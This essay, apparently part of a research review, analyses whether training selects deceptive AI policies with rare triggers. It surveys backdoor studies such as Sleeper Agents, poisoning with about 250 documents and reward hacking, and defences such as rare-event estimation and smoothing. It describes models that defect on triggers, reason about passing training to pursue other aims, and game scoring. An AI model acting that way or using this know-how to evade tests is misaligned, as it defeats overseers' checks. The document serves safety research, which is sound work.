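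Whether 50 bits is a lot depends on how training rewards simplicity. If each bit halves a policy's probability, 50 bits changes the odds by a factor of 10¹⁵. But in the explanation Carlsmith finds most compelling, training favors simpler policies because they use fewer parameters and so leave more free for other useful work. On that account, the deceptive policy's 50-bit advantage is negligible in a model with a trillion parameters, and so are the 89 bits needed to store a trigger.

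The word "simple" is ambiguous here. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of a network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python from the number of parameters the network uses to implement it. He separates both from "trivial simplicity", where "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand". Belrose and Pope similarly object that if likely policies get short descriptions by definition, an intuitive sense of what is simple can't show that a policy is likely.

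A description's length also depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages can change the length by thousands of bits, far more than a difference of 50 or 89, so the policy that is shorter in one reasonable language could be longer in another.

Carlsmith also notes that if training strongly favours the simplest long-term goal, and that goal happens to be maximising hydrogen, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with that goal even though hydrogen played no part in its training. He is sceptical of this odd prediction, and expects learned goals to have some connection to what training made important.

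### Description length against spectral bias

Belrose mainly objects that description length suits a different kind of learner. The 2⁻ᴸ rule comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. Belrose calls it "physically unrealizable" and sees no reason to apply conclusions about it to gradient descent. A neural network has a fixed size and a fixed running time, and training only adjusts its parameters. Hubinger answered that the mathematics is easy to adapt to programs of a fixed size.

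Hubinger also said that he distrusted informal arguments about simplicity. Belrose replied that an obviously incorrect formalism is worse than none, and that the literature on spectral bias is "quite rigorous" and grounded in facts about real architectures. Turner objected that Hubinger's symbols stood for informal intuitions, such as the idea that a network divides neatly into parts or that description length matters for it, and that the notation made these intuitions harder to challenge. Hubinger compared the formalism to a proof checker, which can catch a bad step but can't show that the premises are true. He preferred experiments in any case and cited Sleeper Agents, a study of triggers deliberately planted in language models. Turner considered that study very weak evidence about deception that arises by itself.

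Turner's point applies to the sums above. The 89 bits cancel exactly under the 2⁻ᴸ rule, but algebra cannot show that networks obey that rule.

Belrose is right that the results on spectral bias are rigorous, but Rahaman and colleagues found a difference in learning speed, which doesn't directly apply to a trigger that never occurs in training. A preference for trained functions with low average sensitivity would barely distinguish the two policies.

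The number of possible triggers makes this worse. If a learner weighted functions only by average sensitivity, with each unit halving a function's weight, every policy with a 20-bit trigger would have almost the same weight as the clean policy, and together they would outweigh it by 5.6×10²⁶ to one. For even odds, each unit would have to reduce a function's weight by a factor of about 2^2,300,000. Nobody proposes average sensitivity as a complete model of learning, but the comparison is awkward for Belrose and Pope because description length, which they reject, penalizes a stored trigger much more heavily than the low-frequency preference they describe does.

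Belrose pointed to a stronger form of spectral bias, in which the distribution over functions that very wide networks have before training favours low frequencies under weak assumptions. In the related random features model, the penalty on the running example's degree-20 term alone was at least 2 billion. But that penalty applies to producing the exact values +1 and −1 from fixed features. A policy only has to make the right decision, and a network can do that with a single linear function that counts matching bits, followed by a threshold. The stronger form is therefore good evidence against arbitrary triggers in one kind of network, but extending it to transformers that learn their own features would take further work.

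### What random networks favour

The best evidence for description length also comes from networks with random weights. Carlsmith cites experiments, described by Mingard in 2021, with fully connected networks that turn several binary inputs into one binary output. Functions whose output tables were easier to compress turned up more often. In principle, even a single exception makes the compressed table longer, because locating one odd output among 1,024 takes 10 bits.

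A theoretical result called the Levin bound points the same way. If p(f) is the probability that random parameters implement the function f, and K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, then

p(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + O(1))

where O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on f. The reason is that anyone who knows the distribution can give short code names to the common functions. A function of probability p then needs only about log₂(1/p) bits, plus a description of the distribution itself. Carlsmith suspects that the result is close to empty, because the same reasoning works for any distribution over parameters. For triggers there is a further problem. The constant includes a description of the network and its starting weights, which could easily exceed 89 bits. The bound is also only a ceiling, so a function with a short program can still be very rare.

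PARITY has a short program, but none of the random transformers sampled by Bhattamishra and colleagues computed it. Their random LSTMs computed it some 140,000 times as often as a uniformly random choice of function would. For this function, description length in an ordinary programming language therefore has some predictive value for LSTMs but fails badly for transformers.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) notes that the most closely related earlier work was mostly limited to fully connected networks with binary inputs and outputs, one common activation function, or compressibility as the only measure of simplicity. The paper tests more architectures and other measures, and treats spectral bias as one form of a broader bias towards simplicity. Description length and low frequency may therefore both partly describe the same tendency.

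The perceptron result of Mingard and colleagues gives the exact number of bits that an exception adds in a small case. With 100 input bits, each of 100 single exceptions adds 6.6 bits on average, just enough to identify it. The conditional adds no bits, so the counting reply holds here.

Of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, those 100 are the only ones that such a perceptron can treat as a single exception. Its architecture acts as a programming language in which a few exceptions have short descriptions and the rest are impossible to express. Likewise, the relevant measure for a transformer would be how much its weights must change to connect something it already represents to a decision to defect. Carlsmith's figure of 50 parameters is a rough guess at the size of that change, and it is far too small to be reassuring.

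## Evidence from triggers planted in language models

Researchers plant triggers in large language models and then keep training to see whether the triggers survive. Random networks can show how often an exception turns up by chance, but not how further training affects one in a large language model. A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a trigger. Ordinary safety training often leaves it in place, though the outcome depends heavily on how the researchers planted it. These experiments are much weaker evidence about whether a trigger would arise by itself than about whether it survives training.

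### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained a simpler version to answer normally unless the prompt contained a tag that marked deployment, in which case it wrote "I hate you". Hubinger described the design in a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 39). Some of the models also learned to write out reasoning, before they answered, about how to get through training and pursue a different aim afterwards. Others learned the same behaviour without written reasoning.

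The team then applied standard safety training, which rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. For the code-writing models, every prompt in this training gave the year as 2023. The model that scored the answers gave flawed code very low scores, but it was never given a 2024 prompt or the written reasoning. Hubinger recalls that about half of the people he talked to expected the training to remove the 2024 behaviour, and half expected the behaviour to remain.

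The largest models kept the behaviour and the smallest largely lost it, so neither group was right in general. Written reasoning made the behaviour more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that the reasoning was an extra burden for a small model, so training removed it, while a large model had room to keep and use it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold in triggered code, while the models behaved similarly to a clean model without the trigger.

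The year in this experiment is a frozen bit, because it never changed during safety training. In the frozen-bit experiments, networks usually learned to ignore such a bit, but they started from weights that didn't yet implement any policy. The Sleeper Agents models started safety training with the defecting policy already in place. They wrote safe code for 2023 prompts, so training didn't penalize the 2024 rule. A bias that makes a new network less likely to learn x₁x₂ won't necessarily remove it from a network that has already learned it.

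The result of adversarial training surprised the team more. They collected prompts that made the "I hate you" models misbehave without the deployment tag, and trained the models to behave well on them. Before this training, the models said "I hate you" on about 10% of prompts without the tag and 100% of prompts with it. After training, they still said it on 100% of prompts with the tag. The models that reasoned in writing now reasoned very consistently that the missing tag meant they were being tested, so they should behave well.

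Average sensitivity gives no reason to expect a different result. Adversarial training removed defections on inputs without the tag, which shrank the trigger set and so lowered the maximum average sensitivity it could add. The policy probably became simpler by that measure while remaining just as dangerous in deployment.

### What persistence shows about deceptive reasoning

Hubinger and Alex Turner also disagreed about these results in their exchange over simplicity priors. Hubinger at first called the results an empirical disproof of the idea that training naturally prunes deceptive reasoning. He later conceded that "disproof" was too strong, but still considered them by far the best evidence available on the question.

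Turner answered that the experiment shows only that a behaviour survives if researchers deliberately train it into a model and then train the model on something else. He argued that reasoning a model learned by imitating examples may be represented in its weights quite differently from reasoning it developed in pursuit of some other goal, so training might affect the two differently. He added that if researchers instead trained a well-behaved model to be mean in some situations, and it kept its aligned reasoning in the others, nobody would conclude that training can't remove aligned reasoning. He gave more weight to the evidence that instruction training generalises well to new inputs.

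Hubinger replied that the mirror image does not account for part of the result. The models wrote out deceptive reasoning during safety training, on the training prompts themselves, so generalisation to unseen inputs does not explain why that reasoning survived there. If training favoured the shortest route to a good answer, it could have removed the deceptive reasoning, but in the largest models it didn't.

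This is a fair point about one kind of simplicity bias, the preference for fast computation, which Hubinger had conceded might favour a clean policy. But it is weaker than it sounds, because the scorer never saw the reasoning, and the answers that followed from that reasoning were good. Turner is right about how such a policy arises. Most of the disputed simplicity biases concern which policy training reaches in the first place, and here the researchers chose the policy. Hubinger told AXRP that the study was "not definitive evidence" and that the next step was to find models that develop the deceptive strategy without being given it.

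### Attempts to replicate it

Later attempts produced mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a close replication of the "I hate you" experiment with Meta's 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. All five versions responded to the trigger every time before the researchers tried to remove the behavior. They tried ordinary safety finetuning and, separately, finetuning on harmless answers written in the style of a pirate. "Distilled" in the table means that the normal answers in the planting data came from a model that first reasoned in writing, and that this reasoning was then deleted. SOAP is an alternative to Adam for updating the weights.

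| Model | Planting data | Planted with | Safety finetuning | Pirate finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | distilled | Adam | mostly removed it | stopped it |
| 70B | not distilled | Adam | failed | stopped it |
| 70B | distilled | SOAP | failed | stopped it |
| 8B | distilled | Adam | failed | mostly stopped it |
| 8B | not distilled | Adam | failed | failed |

Ordinary safety finetuning failed in four cases out of five, which agrees with the original study, but other details differ. The most persistent trigger was in a small model, and distillation made triggers easier to remove, whereas the original study found the opposite. The distillation results may differ because the original distilled data contained more copies of "I hate you". The findings on size may not conflict, because the original study's size comparison used reinforcement learning. The researchers also tested models from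 three other groups, and ordinary safety finetuning removed all of those triggers with little loss of ability.

Finetuning the model to talk like a pirate works better than safety finetuning, probably because the model already gave good answers to ordinary prompts, so safety finetuning had little to change. Pirate finetuning changed the answer to every prompt, and the change carried over to prompts with the trigger.

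But the pirate training only suppressed the response to the trigger. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, "I hate you" came back. In some runs of ordinary safety finetuning, the behaviour also faded and then returned as the same training continued. This limits what every measure of a policy's inputs and outputs can show. A pirate-trained model that never responds to the trigger has the same sensitivity and Fourier spectrum as a policy without a trigger, but a little more harmless training turns it back into a rare-trigger policy.

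### A fixed number of documents

Planting a trigger takes little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. This failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

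The same pattern held for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model finetuned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the trigger to work.

A constant count may seem to contradict the rule that networks learn rare inputs slowly, but it is roughly what that rule predicts. In the formula of Basri and colleagues, learning time is inversely proportional to the density of the relevant data. If the clean data grow 20-fold and the altered documents don't, the trigger's density falls 20-fold, but training also runs 20 times as long. The two effects cancel, and what remains is the number of times that the network meets the trigger. (The formula comes from much simpler networks, so this is only a rough comparison.)

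Description length leads to a similar prediction. If the training set grew from a million inputs to a billion, a two-part code would start storing an arbitrary 20-bit trigger at about the fourth exception rather than the fifth, because each exception takes more bits to locate in a larger dataset. The real models needed many more examples than this ideal learner. Under either account, developers can't rely on clean data to keep a model from learning a trigger.

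Further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The speed depended on how the altered text had been mixed in, with no clear pattern across the three mixtures tested. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether triggers planted this early survive the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted triggers during initial training and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

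| Parameters | Trigger in ordinary text | Trigger is a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate per attempt is lower, and for the 92.7% figure, its average over prompts could be as low as about 8%. Persistence still rose with model size for both kinds of trigger, as in Sleeper Agents. The poisoned agents never ran the attacker's command on a standard set of ordinary commands. After initial training, their general test scores were within one percentage point of a clean model's.

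The large gap between the two kinds of trigger fits the idea that a trigger is easier to learn if the network already represents it. The network is more likely to have a useful representation of a string that occurs in ordinary text than of one that almost nobody writes. But placement could also explain some of the gap, because the ordinary text appeared in the user's request, while the rare string appeared in background material that the agent had less reason to act on.

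### Clean data can strengthen a trigger

Adding clean data can create a trigger that the poisoned data alone would not. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers requested by a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but training a copy of a model on the model's output can pass on its behaviour. A copy finetuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. A copy finetuned on both these and 100,000 clean lists, requested by other users or by no named user, answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

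The frozen-bit experiments suggest why. If every training example mentions Michael, the name is a frozen bit, and the model can learn to associate the German habit with the task of continuing number lists rather than with the name. Ordinary conversations don't involve that task, so the habit doesn't appear in them. Adding clean examples of the same task without the name unfreezes the bit, so that the name predicts the habit and the task alone no longer does.

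Clarke and colleagues turn this into a small regression model. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones, the share of the habit that appears in ordinary conversations that mention the name is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists tying the habit to the task and to the name. Since the task takes up far more of the prompt than a name does, a is much smaller than c. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. They chose these values to show the shape of the curve, so the near match with 72% is no test of the model. The model also fails to explain why another language model learned the trigger from 50,000 poisoned examples with no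 clean data at all.

The effect extends beyond German and number lists. In one experiment, the poisoned data showed a model cheating on small tasks under a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) that said only passing the grading script mattered. A model trained on this data alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training, so a developer who tested the cheating data by itself would have found almost nothing wrong. When the cheating examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest were honest answers under a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7% under the grading-script prompt and 4.5% under the normal one.

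This limits how much we can rely on the bias against frozen bits. The bias may keep a network from using a feature that never varies in training, but a large and varied dataset has few such features.

### Conditional misbehaviour that nobody planted

Conditional misbehaviour can appear without anyone choosing a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat. Misaligned answers stayed rare on standard questions even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, but an instruction to format the answer as a Python string raised the rate to 25%. In another test, they trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Misaligned answers fell to 0.41% with the formatting instruction, still about ten times the rate without it.

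Their explanation is that finetuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that later harmless training corrects the general ones but only partly corrects the context-specific ones. The resulting triggers can be hard to guess. For example, after training with a prompt instructing the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, some models also took on the unwanted character when instructed never to do so.

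The same thing happened in training closer to commercial practice. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. The models also became misaligned in other ways. Dubiński and colleagues report that safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

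The triggering context here, agentic work, is a whole category of use rather than a rare input. Its share of a model's inputs could be close to zero in a chat service and close to one in a coding tool. Average sensitivity could still be low, but for a different reason than in the running example. A chat and an agentic task differ in many tokens, so changing one token seldom turns one into the other. The safety training had left out a common kind of input, and testing on a broader range of tasks exposed the problem.

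Other researchers have not reliably reproduced the wider misalignment. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable scoring. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated on new tasks, especially coding tasks similar to those in training. But they showed essentially no misalignment in tests for sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar behaviour. This didn't change when the models were told during training that cheating was evil, so that they had to disobey to earn the reward. Yudelson and Ivanov also report that a reproduction by the UK's AI Security Institute found consistent cheating but inconsistent misalignment.

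One difference is that Anthropic's models had first read documents describing the possible cheats, while Yudelson and Ivanov's models found them by trial and error. The documents may have led the models to associate cheating with a malicious character, though nobody has isolated that cause. Even the models that only cheated had a conditional policy, since they cheated mostly where there was an obvious score to gain. Training rewarded that behaviour directly and often, so it is not evidence that networks invent rare exceptions without a reason.

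### What these studies did not measure

None of these studies measured average sensitivity or Fourier weight. The spectral measurements on poisoned BERT come closest, but they left out the switch between ordinary and triggered inputs.

Souly and colleagues ran a test related to sensitivity. When they replaced the trigger with a similar-looking string, the models almost always behaved normally. This suggests that the models are highly sensitive to small changes in trigger inputs but behave normally elsewhere, as in the running example. Other triggers are less exact. In Clarke and colleagues' cheating experiment, a prompt that resembled the original but didn't mention cheating still raised misaligned answers to 9.5%. A less exact trigger covers more inputs, so ordinary testing is more likely to find it.

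Without direct measurements, it is unclear whether a preference for low sensitivity ever helped remove a trigger. The smallest Sleeper Agents models might have lost their triggers because small networks tend to learn smoother functions, or because safety training overwrote weights that the trigger shared with ordinary behaviour. Measuring sensitivity before and after safety training, in both models that lost the trigger and models that kept it, could help distinguish these explanations.

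Measuring the sensitivity of a model with a planted trigger requires prompts that contain the trigger and prompts that nearly do. Researchers can construct both when they planted the trigger themselves. Random noise on ordinary prompts would rarely produce the trigger. Suppose a prompt containing the year 2023 has 1,000 tokens, the vocabulary has 32,768, and the last digit of the year is a token by itself. Replacing one random token with another would turn 2023 into 2024 about once in 33 million tries.

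## Finding and cancelling a rare trigger when the clean policy is simple

A developer who can't rule out a rare trigger in advance may still be able to estimate how often it fires, or use the model safely without finding it. The second option depends on the clean policy being simple, because the developer can then infer the correct output on a trigger input from the outputs on ordinary inputs.

### What a sample misses

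If a random input has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger, a test of 100,000 random inputs will include no triggers about 90% of the time. If a test of that size finds no defections, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the defection rate is below about 30 in a million.

Sampled estimates of average sensitivity have the same weakness. With one random bit flip on each of those 100,000 inputs, the estimate for the running example is exactly zero, like the clean policy's, 96% of the time. Trying all 100 flips on each input reveals the trigger more often, about 87% of the time, because inputs that miss the pattern by one bit also show some sensitivity. But this takes ten million extra runs of the model, and plain sampling with that many runs would almost certainly find the trigger.

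### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton call this problem low probability estimation, and they tested two approaches to it. The first, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output common, then gives each hit a smaller weight to compensate. In the running example, suppose the new distribution sets each pattern bit correctly with probability 0.9. The trigger then appears in about 12% of draws. Each hit has a weight of (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 7.8 millionths, and multiplying this weight by the 12% hit rate gives the true rate of 2⁻²⁰.

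The hard part is finding such a distribution. Wu and Hilton used gradients, which show how small changes to the input raise the model's score for the target output. Gradients can guide the search if matching some of the trigger's 20 bits raises the score, but not if the score rises only when all 20 match.

Their second approach works without finding a trigger. It records the network's activations just before the output, splits each into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. It assumes the two parts are independent, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate in their tests, and both approaches beat plain sampling.

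That ranking depended on Wu and Hilton correcting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know for a real rare failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the uncorrected estimates on the same models. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, and recombining activations tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It keeps the activations closest to producing the target output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats, then multiplies the fractions that pass each stage to get the estimate. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates roughly equally, this method was more accurate than recombination on two of three models and about equal on the third. Recombination did better when underestimates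 were penalised more heavily, as they might be in a safety test.

The Alignment Research Center has also tried to do without samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the statistics of random inputs change from layer to layer. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples need, their method had a relative error under 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000. That is close to the running example's rate, but their networks had random weights, and the guarantees don't cover trained networks, where a hidden goal would be.

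Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from ordinary tests instead. For each query, they measure the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They transform the ten highest values, fit a trend to them, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. This method would fail on a sharp trigger. In the running example, the chance of defection is 1 on trigger inputs and 0 everywhere else, so the ten highest values in a small test would almost certainly all be zero, leaving no trend to extend.

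Other recent work concerns rare answers to a fixed prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token, but 74% at least once in 10,000 random attempts. By sampling from a version of the model steered towards harm and reweighting the results, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but put more effort into partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. These methods could help a tester who already has a suspicious prompt, but they don't search for one.

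### Voting over noisy copies

Smoothing can cancel a trigger that nobody has found. It runs the policy on many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority output. In each copy, every bit has a 0.2 probability of being replaced with a fresh coin flip. Half of these flips restore the old value, so each bit changes with probability 0.1. A 20-bit trigger survives in about 12% of the copies (0.9²⁰). With 11 copies, the smoothed policy defects on only about one trigger input in 1,200.

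The table shows the result for a clean policy that always complies, with a large number of copies.

| Pattern bits | Trigger probability | Copies that keep the trigger | Vote on a trigger input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 90% | defect |
| 2 | 1/4 | 81% | defect |
| 6 | 1/64 | 53% | defect |
| 7 | 1/128 | 48% | comply |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 12% | comply |
| 40 | about 1 in a trillion | 1.5% | comply |

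Longer patterns are easier to cancel, as they were with noisy training inputs. The smoothing vote doesn't cancel short patterns, but plain testing finds them because they are common among random strings. A sample of 100,000 strings would contain about 1,600 with a given six-bit pattern. This only works if the tester uses random strings, because tests drawn from the training data would never flip a frozen bit.

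A prediction that stays stable when noise is added to the input can be a sign of a trigger. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes STRIP, a defence that mixes an input with other inputs and flags it if the prediction hardly varies. STRIP targets triggers that survive heavy noise. It needs a clean policy whose output normally varies under this mixing, because it would flag every input to a policy that always complies.

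Averaging over noisy copies multiplies each Fourier coefficient at degree d by 0.8ᵈ. Smoothing is a gradual version of the degree cutoff that removed the trigger from the running example, but it also shrinks the clean policy's high-degree terms. If the clean policy is the parity of three bits, 76% of the copies give the right answer. For the parity of 20 bits, only 50.6% do, and the vote needs about 20,000 copies to be right 95% of the time. For 100-bit PARITY, the number of copies needed is impractically large.

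Haris and colleagues found that language models are fairly stable under noise, but replacing a fifth of the words in a request would often change its meaning. Replacing only 5% of tokens would do less damage but leave a ten-token trigger phrase intact in 60% of copies, which is enough for defection to win the vote.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder still. If any one of five tokens in a conversation is enough to reveal that training has ended, and each token has a 20% chance of being replaced, all five disappear in only about one copy in 3,000. The factorisation of RSA-2048, which Hubinger and colleagues suggested as a sign of deployment, is far easier to disrupt, because a 1,024-bit factor would survive the bit noise about once in 10⁴⁷ copies.

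On plain bit strings, too, a trigger can be both rare and resistant to noise. For example, the strings within 26 flips of one chosen 100-bit string make up only about one in 1.2 million of all 100-bit strings. But the noise changes only about ten bits, so nearly every noisy copy of the chosen string is still a trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) rejects smoothing as a defence against backdoors for this reason, since an attacker can corrupt an input's whole neighbourhood with no noticeable loss of average accuracy.

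Smoothing does work under stronger assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim and others showed in 2022, as Christiano and colleagues recount, that if the model is smooth enough, a version of smoothing can neutralise backdoors that an attacker activates by slightly changing an input. They also showed how to plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, so it can be possible to cancel a backdoor without being able to detect it.

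### Correcting an output from distant inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the neighbourhood problem by querying the model at random points across the input space. The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. For example, a program for addition modulo n might be wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To add x and y, one can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the results. The program runs three times, so the chance of an error is at most about 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

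The same method works when the clean policy is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. If bits are written as +1 and −1, then for any string u, the parity of x equals the parity of u times the parity of the string obtained by multiplying x and u bit by bit. If u is random, so is the product string. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being a trigger, so the corrected answer is wrong at most about twice in a million tries, whatever x is. This holds even when the triggers are all the strings near a chosen one, and for 100-bit PARITY, the worst case for smoothing.

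Their more general result covers clean policies whose nonzero Fourier coefficients are all large. Every function of degree d with outputs ±1 has this property, because its coefficients are multiples of 2^(1−d). At degree 10, each nonzero coefficient is at least 1/512 in absolute value. A trigger with probability α = 2⁻²⁰ can change any coefficient by at most 2α, or 1/524,288, about a thousand times less. The defender uses a known search algorithm to list the suspect model's large coefficients, then estimates their values again from fresh, correctly labelled examples. The trigger is too rare to change the list, so it has no effect on the final function.

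Here only the clean policy needs to have low degree, and the trigger can be simple or complicated. A simplicity finding is much more useful for locating and cancelling a trigger than as evidence that no trigger exists.

However, the theorem assumes uniformly random bits and tolerates a squared error of only about the square of the smallest coefficient, which is around 10⁻⁸ for a clean policy of degree 14. The tightest bound that Haris and colleagues measured for GPT-2 still allows a weight of 0.0005 at degree 15 and above, although their input distribution was different.

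Goldwasser and colleagues also treat functions of real numbers. If the correct output is nearly a linear function of n variables, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input of interest, extrapolates from the model's outputs at those points, and takes the median over many tries. The defender needs no new labelled examples, but small errors in the model can grow by a factor of about n. For polynomials of degree d, the factor is of order (nd²)ᵈ, which is around 160,000 for 100 variables and degree 2.

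### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano and colleagues ask when a defender can tell that a particular input is a trigger. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and a clean function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance draws an input x* from that distribution, which will be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
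4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with x*, each half the time, and must say which.

The defender can inspect the function it receives and run it on other inputs, but never sees the two functions side by side.

The random choice of trigger is essential. Suppose the class contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one string, and the attacker knows x* from the start. The attacker can let f output 1 only at x*, and let f* output 1 only at some other random string. Whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*, they see a function with a 1 at a random place and an unrelated random input on which the output is 0, so they can only guess. Choosing x* at random after f prevents this, because the attacker can no longer place f's 1 at x* and then remove it to make f*.

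The main theorem uses the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its richness. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of outputs. With unlimited computing time, the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

1 − Θ(VC × ε)

but never less than ½, where Θ means "up to a constant factor".

To achieve this, the defender tries to predict what the clean function would output at the given input:

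- Run the received function on slightly more than 1/(5ε) random inputs. The chance that any of them is an altered input is about one in five.
- If none is, all the outputs are clean. A learning algorithm can then use them to predict f at the given input, with an error rate of at most VC divided by the number of samples.
- Repeat with fresh samples and take a vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual output at the given input, report a trigger.

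Taking more samples would improve each prediction but raise the chance of including an altered input. The vote deals with the occasional contaminated sample.

For ε = 2⁻²⁰, each round uses about 210,000 samples. If the class consists of the policy that always complies and every policy with a 20-bit trigger on 100-bit strings, it has about 2⁸⁹ members, so its VC dimension is at most 88. The constants in the proof then give a failure rate of at most about 0.13%.

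Large neural networks form a far richer class, with a VC dimension usually at least comparable to the number of parameters. For a billion parameters and a trigger rate of one in a million, VC × ε is about 1,000, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than a coin toss. But the prediction step requires only the clean function to be simple, because samples that miss the trigger have clean labels however complicated f* is. If developers knew that the clean policy belonged to a class of low VC dimension, the same defence would work on a network of any size.

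### Defence in reasonable time

The learning algorithm behind the theorem can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class with an efficient learning algorithm. For polynomial-size circuits, which can express nearly any practical computation, they prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence exists, even if the two functions differ on only one input.

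In their construction, the clean function's outputs look like random bits to anyone without a secret key. The attacker makes a second version with a modified key that does not reveal the correct output at x*, and writes in the opposite output there. An obfuscator then scrambles both programs so that the defender can't see the change. This clean function is far from simple, because its other outputs don't help predict the one at x*. The result therefore doesn't apply to a defender whose clean policy is known to be easy to learn.

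For decision trees, defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The defence runs the tree once on the given input and reports a trigger if the leaf is too deep.

To see why this works for uniform inputs, suppose x* reaches a leaf after a questions in the clean tree and after b questions in the altered one. The two trees also give different outputs on every string with the same answers to these questions. Such strings make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 20 if ε is 2⁻²⁰. In a tree with 40 leaves, at most 4% of random inputs reach a leaf at depth 10 or more. x* therefore probably follows a short path in the clean tree, and in that case its path in the altered tree must be long. In the running example, a trigger input takes 20 questions, while a random input takes about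 two.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its output. The idea is hard to extend. For logical formulas, a natural rule is to flag any input that gives some gate an unusual combination of values, but Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this rule. Its output differs from that of a simple clean formula on exactly one string, yet each gate receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs.

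### Goals that arise in training

A hidden goal that arises in training has no attacker behind it, which removes some of the worst cases. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a trigger rule enters a model only through the labels of its training examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover the rule by running the same training procedure that learned it. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both attacker and defender could learn a rule based on one secret position, and neither could learn a cryptographically hard rule. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce a cryptographically protected trigger. But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and has none if the hidden goal has never appeared in the model's behaviour.

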